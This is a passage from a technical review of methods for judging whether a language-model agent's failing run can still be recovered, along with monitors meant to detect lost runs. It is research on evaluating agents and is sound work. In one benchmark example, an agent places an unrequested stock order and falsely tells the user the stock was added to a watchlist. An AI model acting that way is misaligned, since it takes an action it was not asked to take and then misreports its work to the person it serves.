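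The median failed run had 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first visible sign at about step 16. Zhao and colleagues define the recovery window as the number of steps from decisive error to lock-in, and report a median of 1. An agent typically had one step to correct its mistake, even though the median error and median lock-in were about five steps apart.

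Both figures can be right, because the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences. Three invented runs show how:

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 14 | 11 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

Run B has the median error and the median window, but run C has the median lock-in. Means, unlike medians, can be subtracted, so the mean window here, 4, equals the mean lock-in minus the mean error. The real windows are just as uneven. The window was zero in 39.1% of the failed runs, lasted three steps or more in 43.9%, and lasted more than ten steps in 239 runs. Zhao and colleagues' statement that visible signs appear around ten steps after the decisive error has the same weakness, because it compares two medians, and the second covers only the runs that showed a sign.

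### Why every failed run gets a lock-in point

No recovery is observed in any failed run, so an annotator who looks for a lock-in point in a failed run will always find one, even if the agent was only unlucky. In state W, for example, each try succeeds with probability 0.02 and the agent has ten tries, so its chance of success at the start is 18%. An agent that uses all ten tries and fails has done nothing wrong, but a reader of the finished run sees ten failures in a row and no recovery.

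Read literally, the definition would put lock-in at the decisive error, since no correct recovery follows that either. Every window would then be zero, so the annotators must have used a further judgment. In one example, Zhao and colleagues place lock-in where every later action extends the error instead of correcting it. This criterion describes the agent's behavior, so a window of one step means that the agent stopped moving toward a correction after one step, even if the correction may have been available for much longer.

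One case shows that a run can remain recoverable after the agent has made a mistake. An agent had to create a shared directory, and its command began with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. The command failed because `sudo` was not found. The agent then tried, in a single line, to create the directory without `sudo` and add a user group with `sudo`. It got the same error, concluded that it lacked permission, and built the directory elsewhere. But the shell runs the second half of such a line only if the first half has worked, so the directory already existed in the right place. Nothing in the environment stopped the agent from going back to it at any later step.

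The label depends on how the run ends as well as on the state. Before step 6 of the Matplotlib run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. If annotators read all 32, the 23 failures would each get a lock-in point and the 9 successes none, although all of them started from the same state. Zhao and colleagues also found at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs, and the agents recovered from these in a median of 5 steps. The errors in failed runs may have been harder to undo, or the agents may have been less lucky. Annotators can't tell these explanations apart by reading each run once.

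This weakens the advice that Zhao and colleagues draw from their labels. They report that 82% of failed runs continued after recovery had become impossible, and suggest that detecting this point would save computation. The group that used the most extra computation, 24% of the failed runs, kept repairing the wrong problem for a median of 21 more steps. Most of these runs plausibly had little chance of recovery, but nobody restarted them from lock-in to check.

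Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model could recognize lock-in without knowing how the run ended. They cut 600 runs, half of them successful, at various points, which gave 2,659 partial runs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each partial run and predicted whether it had passed lock-in. When it predicted lock-in, it was right 82% of the time. But it found only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. Its median warning time was zero steps.

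Recall was low partly because the monitor could not see the task's requirements. Once it could, recall rose from 3% to 22% on runs that failed because the agent ignored a stated requirement. On runs that failed because of the environment, recall barely changed, from 38% to 42%, since those errors show up in the output anyway. In the remaining misses, the monitor may have failed to recognize a lost state, or it may have correctly declined to call a state lost when the agent still had a fair chance and later failed.

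### Proof from the environment's code

A label that doesn't depend on how a run ended has to come from the environment. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 errors that language-model agents had made in simulated tool environments. τ²-bench simulates customer service for telecom and banking, with a simulated user. BFCL gives the agent a series of scripted requests that change stored data. AppWorld simulates personal apps, such as payments. For each error, Dokme and colleagues saved the state just after the mistake, and before testing any agent on it they gave it one of three labels:

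- A fix is demonstrated if they ran a sequence of permitted actions from the saved state and it undid the error.
- A fix is proven impossible if the environment's code shows that no available operation can produce the corrected state.
- Otherwise the label is unknown.

| Environment | Errors | Fix demonstrated | Proven impossible | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 38 | 18 | 4 | 16 |
| BFCL | 37 | 19 | 11 | 7 |
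| AppWorld | 54 | 20 | 0 | 34 |
| Total | 129 | 57 | 15 | 57 |

These proportions are weak evidence of how often agents' errors are irreversible, because Dokme and colleagues chose the errors to balance different kinds, and simple cases were more likely to get a definite label. All 26 AppWorld errors that changed several things at once are labeled unknown, whereas a demonstrated fix typically involves a single field.

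One BFCL error shows how to prove that recovery is impossible. A user asked the agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order to buy one share at 100, order number 12446, and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. Correcting the error means returning the order book and the order counter to their initial values. The trading program can mark an order as cancelled but cannot remove it, and its counter only goes up.

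The proof, or certificate, relies on the property of the state that order 12446 is in the book and the counter is above its initial value.

1. The property holds immediately after the agent places the order.
2. Every permitted operation preserves it. Cancelling the order changes its status but leaves it in the book, a new order raises the counter further, and no operation lowers the counter or deletes an entry.
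3. The corrected state does not have the property.

So no sequence of operations leads to the corrected state. The states with this property form a closed set that contains no goal state, like the states that the backward search leaves outside L. Nobody has to list the states in this closed set, because a checker goes through the program's few operations instead of the unlimited number of possible order books.

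The certificate is only as good as its target. The error is irreversible here because the target requires an order book in which the order never appeared. A user who found the order cancelled would probably consider the matter settled, and the error can be fixed if the target accepts a cancelled order.

A certificate can also make a recoverable state look lost if its author overlooks an operation, such as a reset function or a second tool that writes to the same database. This is the missing-transition error. The method also requires the code, which is available for a benchmark but rarely for a live website. A fix that someone has carried out is safer evidence because it requires no claim about what the other operations do.

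Dokme and colleagues then had 12 language models continue from the saved states. In 720 attempts, no run corrected an error that had been proven impossible to correct, which fits the certificates. A single correction would have refuted a certificate, but the test is weak because the same models seldom corrected the fixable errors either. The models corrected four of the 57 unknown errors, so counting "unknown" as "lost" would have been wrong for at least those four.

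### When the window for repair closes

The same evidence can establish when a run becomes lost. To identify the exact action, Dokme and colleagues require a demonstrated fix from the state just before it and a certificate of impossibility for the state just after it. They applied this test to 30 of the BFCL runs in which the errors had occurred. In 9, the run became lost at the erroneous action itself, as it did for the stock order. In 14, the run was still recoverable at the end, and in 7 they could not tell.

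So in none of the 23 settled cases did the window close some way into the run, between the error and the end. The seven unsettled runs may include such cases. Still, the contrast with annotation is large. Where the proofs gave an answer, most errors stayed fixable to the end, an outcome that the annotators' definition cannot record for a failed run. (The two studies used different tasks, so the difference in their numbers doesn't measure the annotators' error.)

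### Undoing the error and finishing the task

All the labels above concern undoing one error. Dokme and colleagues record separately whether the agent can undo the error, whether it can finish the task, and whether it can recover completely. Complete recovery requires undoing the error, finishing the task and leaving protected data intact. If there is a user, the agent must also achieve what the user wanted, follow the service policy, make no false claims and tell the user about the mistake.

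An agent can reach one of these targets, such as passing the task's test, and miss another, such as undoing the error. In AppWorld, 84 continuations passed the task's original test, but 40 of them left the error in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment. In τ²-bench, Llama-3.3-70B undid 10 errors when given guidance on the repair but completed no recovery, because the user's request was still unmet in all ten.

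All 18 τ²-bench errors in the middle column of the table have a demonstrated correction, but only 4 have a demonstrated route to complete recovery. Nobody knows whether such a route exists for the other 14. The label "recoverable" on its own could therefore refer to all 18 errors or only to those 4.

When recovery is measured also matters, because an agent can undo its own repair. With repair guidance, the agent corrected the error at some point in 84 BFCL runs, then reversed the correction in 13 of them. It corrected the error again in one of those 13, so 72 runs ended with the error fixed.

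### At least one of n continuations

Researchers who train models to reason often use a test that takes less compute. They restart the model n times from a state and call the state recoverable if at least one attempt succeeds.

In *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026) wanted to find the points in a failed solution from which it is worth letting a model try again during training. They took 6,346 candidate positions from 636 failed solutions, generated eight continuations from each position, and labeled it recoverable if any continuation reached the correct answer. Later positions were recoverable less often. A simple model that used only relative position predicted the label with an AUC of 0.68, which is better than guessing but far from reliable for a single position.

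Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on competition mathematics in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, marked the first invalid passage in each failed solution, and people checked its work. Zhu and colleagues then generated several continuations from the last valid passage. They call a failure locally recoverable if at least one continuation was correct, which happened in more than 20% of the failed solutions.

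Zhu and colleagues restart the model before the error, so their label shows that the model could have avoided the mistake, but not that it could have recovered after making it. In the Matplotlib run, the same test would very probably label the state before step 6 recoverable, even though the model failed in all 32 continuations from the state after that step.

The label also depends on n. If the model succeeds from a state with probability V, and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − V)ⁿ. The state therefore gets the label "recoverable" with probability

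1 − (1 − V)ⁿ

| V | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 32 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 15% | 48% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The rule labels a state with V = 0.1 recoverable 57% of the time with eight attempts and 97% of the time with 32, even though the state and the model are the same.

In effect, the rule sets a soft cut-off on V. The two labels are equally likely when V = 1 − 0.5^(1/n), or roughly 0.7/n. This cut-off is 0.16 for four attempts, 0.083 for eight and 0.021 for 32, so doubling the number of attempts roughly halves it. Zhu and colleagues' definition requires "multiple" continuations without fixing how many, and their figure of 20% would rise with more attempts, because each one is another chance to reach a correct answer.

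Guo and colleagues' results show the effect. They sampled K answers to each problem of a mathematics test and counted a problem as solved if at least one answer was correct, which is the one-of-n rule applied to the start of the task. The untrained model solved 63.8% of the problems at K = 8 and 91.4% at K = 128. A version trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, solved 78.7% at K = 8 and 88.4% at K = 128, so the choice of K also changed which model scored higher.

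The rule is especially unreliable for finding the step at which a run was lost. Suppose V stays at 0.1 over ten consecutive positions. With eight attempts at each, every position has a 43% chance of being labeled "lost", and there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of the ten will be. Someone who takes the first "lost" position as the point of no return will place it, on average, between the second and third positions, although the agent's chances never changed.

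You can't work out the average chance of success from the share of recoverable positions. With n = 8 attempts per position, about half of the positions would count as recoverable if V, the chance that an attempt succeeds, were 1 in half of them and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.5. The same share would count as recoverable if V were 0.083 in all of them. Reporting how many attempts succeeded, as Shen and colleagues did with 9 out of 32, keeps information that the yes-or-no label loses.

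Failures alone can't show that a state is lost, but a success proves that it was not, if the check of the answer is sound. The check can mislead because a model sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. This proof is of limited interest for written reasoning, since a model that has made a mistake in a calculation can always write that it was wrong and start again, as long as it has room left. Guo and colleagues print a solution in which the model mixes up hours and minutes, notices the mistake and solves the problem again. P\* is therefore 1 almost everywhere in such tasks, and the label measures only the model's own chance of success.

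### Errors with a known fix that no model corrected

Dokme and colleagues' data let us compare the errors that the environment allows tool-using agents to fix with those the agents do fix. The researchers continued each run under four conditions: without help, with a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, with the location of that action, and with guidance on the repair. Of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix, the agents did not correct 12 in any run (3 in BFCL and 9 in AppWorld).

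These 12 states are recoverable under the environment's rules. Neither BFCL nor AppWorld has a simulated user whose replies could vary, and the fix worked when Dokme and colleagues executed it, so P\* for undoing the error is 1 or very close to 1. But the one-of-n rule labels all 12 lost. Each of the three BFCL errors had almost 200 attempts, counting repeated runs, so the average chance of success across the models and conditions was probably below 2%.

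The AppWorld evidence is thinner, with about 40 attempts per error from ten models, but those models always chose the most likely next token. An agent that does this should act the same way every time it starts from the same state, so a single failure is almost enough to show that V is 0 for that agent in that configuration.

Some of the agents may have lacked information needed for the fix. To restore a deleted record, an agent has to know what was in it, and the repair guidance never included values that appeared only in the benchmark's answer key. With guidance, models restored deleted records in 2 of 60 runs. P\* can be 1 even when the agent lacks this information, as with the unknown password.

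Missing information can't fully explain why models leave errors uncorrected. In a separate test on 18 fixable BFCL errors, Dokme and colleagues gave ten models the exact calls that would undo each error, including the arguments. The error still remained at the end of 106 of the 180 runs.

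## How to estimate a language-model agent's remaining chance of success

The fraction of continuations from a state that succeed estimates V, the agent's own chance of success from that state. Shen and colleagues measured this fraction at about 24 points along each of 47 failed runs, including the Matplotlib run, to track V from the first step to the last.

### Resuming a failed run

The runs come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and the benchmark's tests decide whether it has fixed the bug. It may take 100 steps, so after t steps the quantity to estimate is

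V(hₜ) = Pr(success, given the history hₜ and 100 − t remaining steps)

The history hₜ consists of the task and every action and output up to step t. The procedure for one failed run has five parts:

1. Replay: start a fresh container (an isolated copy of the machine the agent worked on) and execute the recorded commands in order.
2. Check: after each command, compare the output, the return code and the set of changed files with the recording. Masking rules fixed in advance ignore differences such as timestamps and temporary paths. Any other mismatch disqualifies the run.
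3. Save: store an image of the container at fixed points, called anchors. These are the start, every fifth step up to step 50, every tenth step after that, and the step before the last.
4. Resume: load an image, give the agent its recorded history with nothing added, and let it continue with the remaining steps and a new random seed.
5. Count: run the tests on each result. The estimate of V is the number of successes divided by the number of continuations.

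For a point between two anchors, Shen and colleagues start from the nearest earlier image and replay the steps up to that point, with the same check.

### Spending continuations where they matter

If the remaining chance of success, V, is 0.5, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.18 with 8 continuations and 0.09 with 32. Using 32 everywhere would take a lot of compute, so Shen and colleagues start with a rough curve of V and add continuations where V seems to fall.

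| Stage | Continuations | Average per run |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 8 from every anchor | 111 |
| Bisection | 8 from the midpoint between neighboring anchors that differ by at least 0.25, then repeated halving down to consecutive steps | 35 |
| Confirmation | 32 in total on each side of the largest drop | 72 |
| Point of no return | 24 in total at the first anchor with no successes, then a search backwards for the earliest such point | 58 |
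| Label probes | at least 16 in total before and after each step that a judge marked as the mistake | 55 |

The total is 331 continuations per run. The label probes serve only to test the judges, so a curve without them costs about 276.

### Decisive step, onset and point of no return

Shen and colleagues define three markers on the curve of V:

- The decisive step is the step with the largest drop.
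- The onset is the first step with a statistically significant drop, according to a one-sided Fisher exact test at the 5% level. This test gives the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference between two success counts.
- The point of no return is the first step after which the upper confidence limit on V is at most 0.15 and stays there until the end of the run.

The markers can be far apart. Suppose V falls from 0.7 to 0.4 at step 8, holds steady, and then falls to 0 at step 30. Given enough continuations, the onset is step 8, while the decisive step and the point of no return are both step 30. If V instead falls from 0.7 to 0.2 at step 8 and then declines slowly, reaching 0 at step 40, the decisive step is 8 and the point of no return comes much later.

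Estimates from 8 continuations fluctuate even where V is constant, and each dip would count as a drop. To prevent this, the researchers fit the non-increasing curve closest to the estimates and look for its largest drop. The fit also removes real recoveries. In one run on a Django bug, 2 of 8 continuations succeeded from step 60 and 8 of 8 from step 70, although the original run went on to fail. Two of the 47 curves contain a rise too large to attribute to noise.

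### What 24 failures in a row can establish

The upper confidence limit comes from Wilson's formula. With k successes in n continuations and p = k/n, it is

upper limit = [ p + z²/2n + z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% limit. With no successes the formula reduces to z²/(n + z²), so 0 of 24 gives 2.71/26.71, or about 0.10. One success in 24 gives about 0.17. Only the first result certifies that V is below 0.15. (The paper's appendix prints 0.19 for one success, apparently a slip, but the verdict is the same.) An exact binomial calculation gives slightly higher limits, 0.12 and 0.18, and again the same verdicts.

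A state with V = 0.15 produces 24 failures in a row only 2% of the time, so a false certificate at any single point is unlikely. But a state with V = 0.05 fails to get a certificate 71% of the time, because at least one of the 24 continuations succeeds. If V declines slowly, the certified point can therefore come well after V has fallen below 0.15.

The upper limit on V stays above zero no matter how many continuations fail. Bringing it below 0.01 takes about 270 failures with no successes, and 0.001 takes about 2,700. Sampling can therefore show only that V is small, and only for the agent and budget tested.

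The backward search also tests several points in each run and takes the earliest that passes, which raises the overall chance of a false certificate. In 4 of the 47 runs, the certified point comes before the decisive step, which should not happen if the chance of success was already gone. In one of them, a run on a bug in the Sphinx documentation tool, the certificate is at step 76, but 4 of 8 continuations succeeded from step 94 and 8 of 8 from step 96. This violates the definition, which requires V to stay low after the certified point.

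V stays constant on average over the agent's own runs, so if it was 0.10 at step 76, at most one run in nine would later reach 0.9. Either this run made unusually fast progress in those 20 steps or one of the estimates is badly off, and we can't tell which from the counts.

### Sudden and gradual losses

Shen and colleagues used 15,576 continuations to build the 47 curves. They call a loss a cliff if the largest drop on the fitted curve accounts for at least half of the total loss, and an erosion otherwise. By this rule, 17 failures were cliffs and 30 were erosions.

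In a sudden failure on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the fitted chance of success started at 1.00, fell by 0.65 at step 19 and was then zero. In a gradual failure on the symbolic mathematics library SymPy, the agent succeeded in 6 of 8 continuations from step 5. At step 7 it blamed the wrong function for the bug, and its chance of success declined over about 20 steps while it pursued that idea. The certified point of no return was step 28, and the largest drop was only 20% of the total loss.

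The split between sudden and gradual failures depends on the cut-off. In four of the 17 sudden failures, the largest drop was almost exactly half of the total loss, so a cut-off of 0.51 would have given 13 sudden and 34 gradual failures. The general finding doesn't depend on this choice of cut-off, since the largest drop's median share of the total loss was 0.39.

The decisive step, where the largest loss occurred, usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. Reading actions made up 81% of decisive steps and 75% of all steps, so the type of action barely helps identify the decisive step. As in the Matplotlib run, the harm tended to come from the conclusions the agent drew from its reading.

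The point of no return came a median of 6 steps after the decisive step. The median was 2 steps for sudden failures and 13 for gradual ones, so gradual failures leave more time to intervene.

### Judges' "first mistake" labels

A cheaper and more common way to find where a run went wrong is to ask a language model. Shen and colleagues gave four models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3, the text of each run and asked for the earliest wrong step. The models could also answer that there was no mistake. Their 188 answers on the failed runs compare with the curves as follows:

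| Position of the label | Answers |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 67 |
| At the decisive step | 7 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |
| "No mistake" | 26 |

(Where the researchers could not narrow the largest drop down to one step, they counted any label inside the interval that contains it as a match.)

The label probes give more direct evidence because they don't depend on where the decisive step is. For 107 of the 162 labels (66%), the agent's measured chance of success did not fall at the labeled step, and it fell by 0.2 or more for only 9. Noise affects these figures but does not support the judges' labels. When V is 0.3 on both sides of a step, two sets of 16 continuations show no drop about 58% of the time, and when V is 0 on both sides, they never show a drop. A share of 66% is therefore roughly what we would expect if almost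 none of the labeled steps had changed the agent's chances.

The judges also disagreed with each other. Among pairs of models from different generations, GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed most often, giving the same answer for 21 of the 57 runs. The two GPT-6 models each found a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. None of the four judges found a mistake in the scikit-learn run, where the chance of success collapsed at step 19.

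A human annotator with a software background, who did not know how the runs ended, did little better. Of the annotator's 23 labels on failed runs, 2 were at the decisive step and 10 came after the point of no return. Shen and colleagues also scored each judge by the share of a run's total loss that falls within one step of its label. The two GPT-6 models scored 0.16, the human scored 0.14, and a randomly chosen step scored 0.04.

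These results show that the labels are a poor guide to where this agent's chances fell, but the labeled steps may still be mistakes. V doesn't drop at errors that the agent makes every time, so a judge can correctly mark a serious mistake at a step where the curve shows no drop. Choosing the right moment to restart this agent requires the curve, but the labels may still help someone improve the agent.

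The comparison gave similar results with a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 34% of its attempts, while the main agent solved 68%. Using 60 failed runs and 20,720 continuations, Shen and colleagues found 20 sudden and 40 gradual losses, with the decisive step at a median of 27% of the way through the run. Only 14 of 240 judge answers matched the decisive step, and the chance of success didn't fall at 63% of the labeled steps tested. The point of no return came a median of 19 steps after the decisive step. This is a limited replication because both agents come from the same model family and run in the same program.

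### How precisely the method finds a single step

Shen and colleagues tested their method by treating the 47 fitted curves as the truth, simulating new continuations from them and running the whole schedule again, 20 times per curve. The simulated schedule found the exact decisive step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. It was exact in 39% of trials on sudden failures and 22% on gradual ones, where several small drops are close in size to the largest.

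The estimate had done far better in an earlier test on 2,000 artificial curves, where it was within one step 94% of the time on curves with a single drop of at least 0.4. Real curves seldom have such a clean drop. Both sides of the final decisive step were estimated from 32 continuations in only 13 of the 47 runs. In the others, the drop that the researchers had chosen to confirm shrank when they ran more continuations, and a smaller drop that they had not confirmed became the largest. This happens because chance has usually inflated the largest of many noisy differences.

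Skipping the confirmation stage reduced the number of continuations from 276 to 147, but the share of exact answers fell to 16%. Shen and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to score a tool by whether it names the exact step, and recommend scoring it by the share of the loss that lies near the step it proposes.

### Checks on the curves

Each continuation gets only the steps that remained in the original run, so V can fall just because fewer steps are left. About 31% of the continuations ran out of steps. The share was 62% in runs that had originally hit the 100-step limit and 6% in the rest. When ten runs were screened again with a full 100 steps from every anchor, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs and moved later in the other four.

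The Matplotlib run was one of those four, and its largest drop moved from step 6 to step 41. On a fitted curve, that can happen only if at least one continuation from step 40 succeeded. The agent could apparently still fix the bug from there sometimes when it had 100 steps left instead of 60. The problem was worse for the weaker agent, which ran out of steps in 58% of its continuations, above the 35% limit Shen and colleagues had set. In all ten runs that they rechecked, the decisive step moved later.

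They also repeated the screening at 30 anchors with new random seeds. The median difference between the two estimates was zero, but this overstates the agreement because at 15 of the anchors no continuation succeeded either time. At the other 15, the two estimates matched at six and differed by up to 3 successes in 8, with a median difference of one.

A third check compared continuations from the start of a run with the agent's original attempts at the same task. All five runs tested passed this check, but it is weak with only eight attempts on each side. A run with 0 successes on one side and 4 on the other would also have passed.

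Replaying worked for 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 printed values that differ each time, such as random tokens, so the researchers dropped them rather than continue from a state that might not match the original. Replaying worked for 90% of runs that had hit the step limit but only 60% to 71% of runs in which the agent had submitted an answer, so the final set contains somewhat too many runs that hit the limit. Replaying would presumably fail far more often for an agent that works on live websites or sends real messages, because its environment cannot be rebuilt from a list of commands.

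The choice of tasks limits the results most. Only 21 of the 150 tasks were selected, because the agent had to solve a task in two to six of eight tries. If an agent almost never solves a task, its chance is near zero from the start, so no step can lower it much. But 280 of the 380 failed attempts were on tasks that the agent solved at most once, and only 84 were on the 21 selected tasks. The finding that the decisive step comes early therefore applies to about a fifth of this agent's failures.

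Eight tries also measure a task's difficulty only roughly, so some tasks probably qualified because the agent got lucky. The agent fixed the Matplotlib bug in two of its eight original tries, which was enough to qualify the task. But when Shen and colleagues restarted another failed run on the same bug from the beginning, all 24 continuations failed. The certified point of no return for that run is step 0, before the agent had done anything.

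### Comparing a continuation with a fresh start

A curve of V shows how the agent's chances changed, but not whether its work so far was worth the effort. Judging that requires comparing its chances with those of a new attempt given the same resources. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) makes this comparison for two small language models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, that solve competition mathematics problems in writing. The models use no tools, so the study is more relevant to the method of measurement than to agents.

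Bulut cut each model's written solution to each of 89 problems at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) and generated four continuations from each point. Each continuation had 1,024 tokens for reasoning and 512 for the answer. In some solutions the success rate jumped to 75% or more, which looks like a breakthrough. But with 4,096 tokens, Ministral solved the same problems from a point 16 tokens into its solution. Its apparent breakthroughs occurred where the remaining work began to fit into 1,024 tokens.

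The control is a set of fresh attempts with various token budgets. Write p(t) for the success rate of continuations from token t with B more tokens, and R(C) for the success rate of fresh attempts with C tokens. The advantage of the existing work is

advantage(t) = p(t) − R(t + B)

so a fresh attempt gets as many tokens as the original solution and its continuation used together. In only 1 of the 178 combinations of problem and model did the earlier work bring a success rate of at least 75%, with an advantage of at least 0.5, on a problem that a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens did not solve equally well.

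Continuing from the earlier work beat starting again in all nine cases with long solutions and exactly matched budgets, by a median of 0.31. But when four similar cases with approximately matched budgets are included, a fresh attempt with the largest budget tested also reached the 75% mark in 11 of the 13. The earlier work mostly saved tokens, and seldom led to a solution the model could not have found from scratch.

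Fresh attempts also show why a model fails. Excluding problems it could solve almost immediately, Ministral solved 0% of problems from scratch with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. Gemma's share stayed between 10% and 12%. At 1,024 tokens, Ministral failed because it ran out of tokens, while Gemma usually failed because the problem was too hard.

Shen and colleagues use a different baseline, a fresh run with only the steps that remain. Suppose an agent has used 40 of its 100 steps and V is now 0.3. A fresh run succeeds half the time with 100 steps and 20% of the time with 60. We can use Bulut's baseline to judge the work already done, which lowered the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3. The remaining-steps baseline is the right one for deciding what to do next. Continuing is better than restarting here, because a restarted run would have only 60 steps and a 0.2 chance of success.

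### States that stay in between

Bulut's data also show how often a state is neither nearly lost nor nearly certain. In 148 cases, one to three of the first four continuations succeeded. Bulut added four more to each:

| Successes in 8 | Cases |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 55 |
| 3 to 5 | 55 |
| 6 to 8 | 38 |

Because he had selected these cases for their mixed results, some of them would look intermediate by chance. He did not use the four added continuations to select the cases, and their results were also mixed in 58% of them. If the chance of success had been close to 0 or 1 in nearly all the states, the added continuations would mostly have agreed with each other.

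Eight attempts are too few to estimate a single state's chance of success, V, precisely. A state with V = 0.5 gives three to five successes 71% of the time, but a state with V = 0.2 or V = 0.8 also does so 20% of the time. The result supports the graded definition for the group as a whole, because many states have a true V in the middle range, and calling them "recoverable" or "lost" would misdescribe them.

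### When difficulty passes for insight into the run

Resuming a run hundreds of times is too slow for a monitor that has to act while the agent works. The monitor could instead predict success from the run so far. Published probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, seem to do this well, with reported AUCs of 0.79 to 0.95 for predicting whether a solution will be correct, in some cases after only a few tokens. Bulut argues that these scores may reflect only how hard the problem is.

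Suppose a model attempts two problems equally often, solving the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. A predictor that only recognizes the problem, and gives every attempt at the easy one the higher score, has an AUC of 0.90. But it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem, because it estimates V at the start of a run and never updates it.

In general, the AUC over all attempts is a weighted average:

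AUC = λ × AUC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUC between problems

λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem. A predictor that depends only on the problem has a within-problem AUC of exactly 0.5. If the data contain one attempt per problem, λ is 0 and the AUC does not measure how well the predictor separates successful from failed attempts at the same problem.

Bulut tested this on public data. For 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, he predicted each result from the success rate of other attempts at the same problem, without using the solution's text, and got an AUC of 0.873. He then rebuilt a published probe that reads a model's activations at the fourth token. Its AUC was 0.849 over all problems, close to the published 0.84. Among attempts at the same problem, measured on 22 problems with 256 attempts each, its AUC was 0.496, no better than guessing, and it stayed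 near 0.5 at every later point up to token 512.

Early signs of failure may still exist for some problems. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each problem, it worked well on 3 of the 22. In two of those, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without much reasoning. A separate test on his own two models found no gain from early signals, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out a moderate gain.

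The same check applies to any monitor meant to recognize a lost run. Its evaluation should include several runs of the same task, both successful and failed, and report how well the monitor separates them. If only one run per task is available, the monitor's score needs to predict the outcome better than the task alone does.

### A cheaper estimate from recorded runs

Another way to avoid continuations is to fit a model to existing runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses an absorbing Markov chain, in which a run moves between a few labeled states with fixed probabilities until it ends in success or failure. An algorithm groups similar steps into states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying. The transition probabilities come from counting how often one kind of step follows another.

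Suppose the recorded runs of an agent give two states and these probabilities:

| From | To Explore | To Edit | To success | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Edit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The chances of success satisfy the Bellman equation for V, with the groups in place of the full states:

V(Explore) = 0.7 V(Explore) + 0.2 V(Edit)

V(Edit) = 0.3 V(Explore) + 0.3 V(Edit) + 0.3

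The chance of success is 0.4 from Explore and 0.6 from Edit. In matrix form, the chances are V = (I − Q)⁻¹ r, where Q holds the probabilities of moving between the groups, r holds the probabilities of moving directly to success, and I is the identity matrix. With only d steps left, the formula becomes V = (I − Q^d)(I − Q)⁻¹ r. From Explore with three steps left, the chance is 0.12. This method uses one set of records to estimate the chance for every group and every number of remaining steps, without resuming any runs.

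This method requires strong assumptions. The next step may depend only on the current group, not on how the agent got there. The probabilities must be the same at step 5 and step 50, and every run must eventually end. Under the first assumption, the estimate can miss a drop in the chance of success. In the Matplotlib run, grouping steps by type of action would put steps 5 and 6 both under Explore and give them the same chance of success, although the measured chance collapsed at step 6. Grouping steps by the agent's written reasoning might separate them, but only if the groups distinguish a right idea from a wrong one.

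The counting method also hides dead ends because it adds 1 to every count, which causes the smoothing error described earlier for learned models. Suppose a chain has five groups, one of which is a dead end with no chance of success. The records contain 100 steps from that group, of which 99 lead back to it and one leads to failure. After the adjustment, the chances of moving to success, failure or one of the other four groups are in the ratio 1:2:4, so the estimated chance of success is at least 1/7, or about 14%. This error arises even though the records contain plenty of steps from that group.

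*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives two tests for rejecting a bad model. One uses the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, to compare the chain with a version that remembers the last two groups instead of one. The other compares predicted and observed times to success. On 15 simulated data sets where the next step depended on the last two, the memory test rejected the chain every time and the timing test never did, so a user needs both. The timing test uses only successful runs, so it doesn't check whether the estimated chance of success is right.

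On data not used in the fit, the predicted share of runs that succeed by each step was within 0.053 of the observed share for all seven simulated agents. But a Markov chain generated the data, so the result shows only that the method can recover a chain where one exists. The paper reports no such test on recorded runs of real agents. It also checks the prediction only from the start of a run, whereas a recoverability measure has to be accurate from the middle of a run.

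One of the paper's own diagnostics suggests a problem for real data. If every run had the same chance p of success, k independent runs would all succeed with probability p^k, so a much higher observed rate means that the runs differ in some hidden way. The main agent in Shen and colleagues' study succeeded in 68% of its attempts, so if every task had the same chance of success, it would succeed on all eight tries about 5% of the time. It did so on 77 of the 150 tasks, or 51%. A single chain fitted to all those runs would average over easy and hard tasks and give the same estimate for both. Fitting a separate chain to each task would avoid this, but it would require many runs of every task, which removes much of the method's advantage.

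## Which definition to use for which purpose

V can be close to 0 in a state where P\* is 1, so the right definition depends on what someone wants to decide. The table gives a suitable definition for each of five common purposes.

| Purpose | What to measure | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or restart a run | V, next to the chance of a fresh start | graded |
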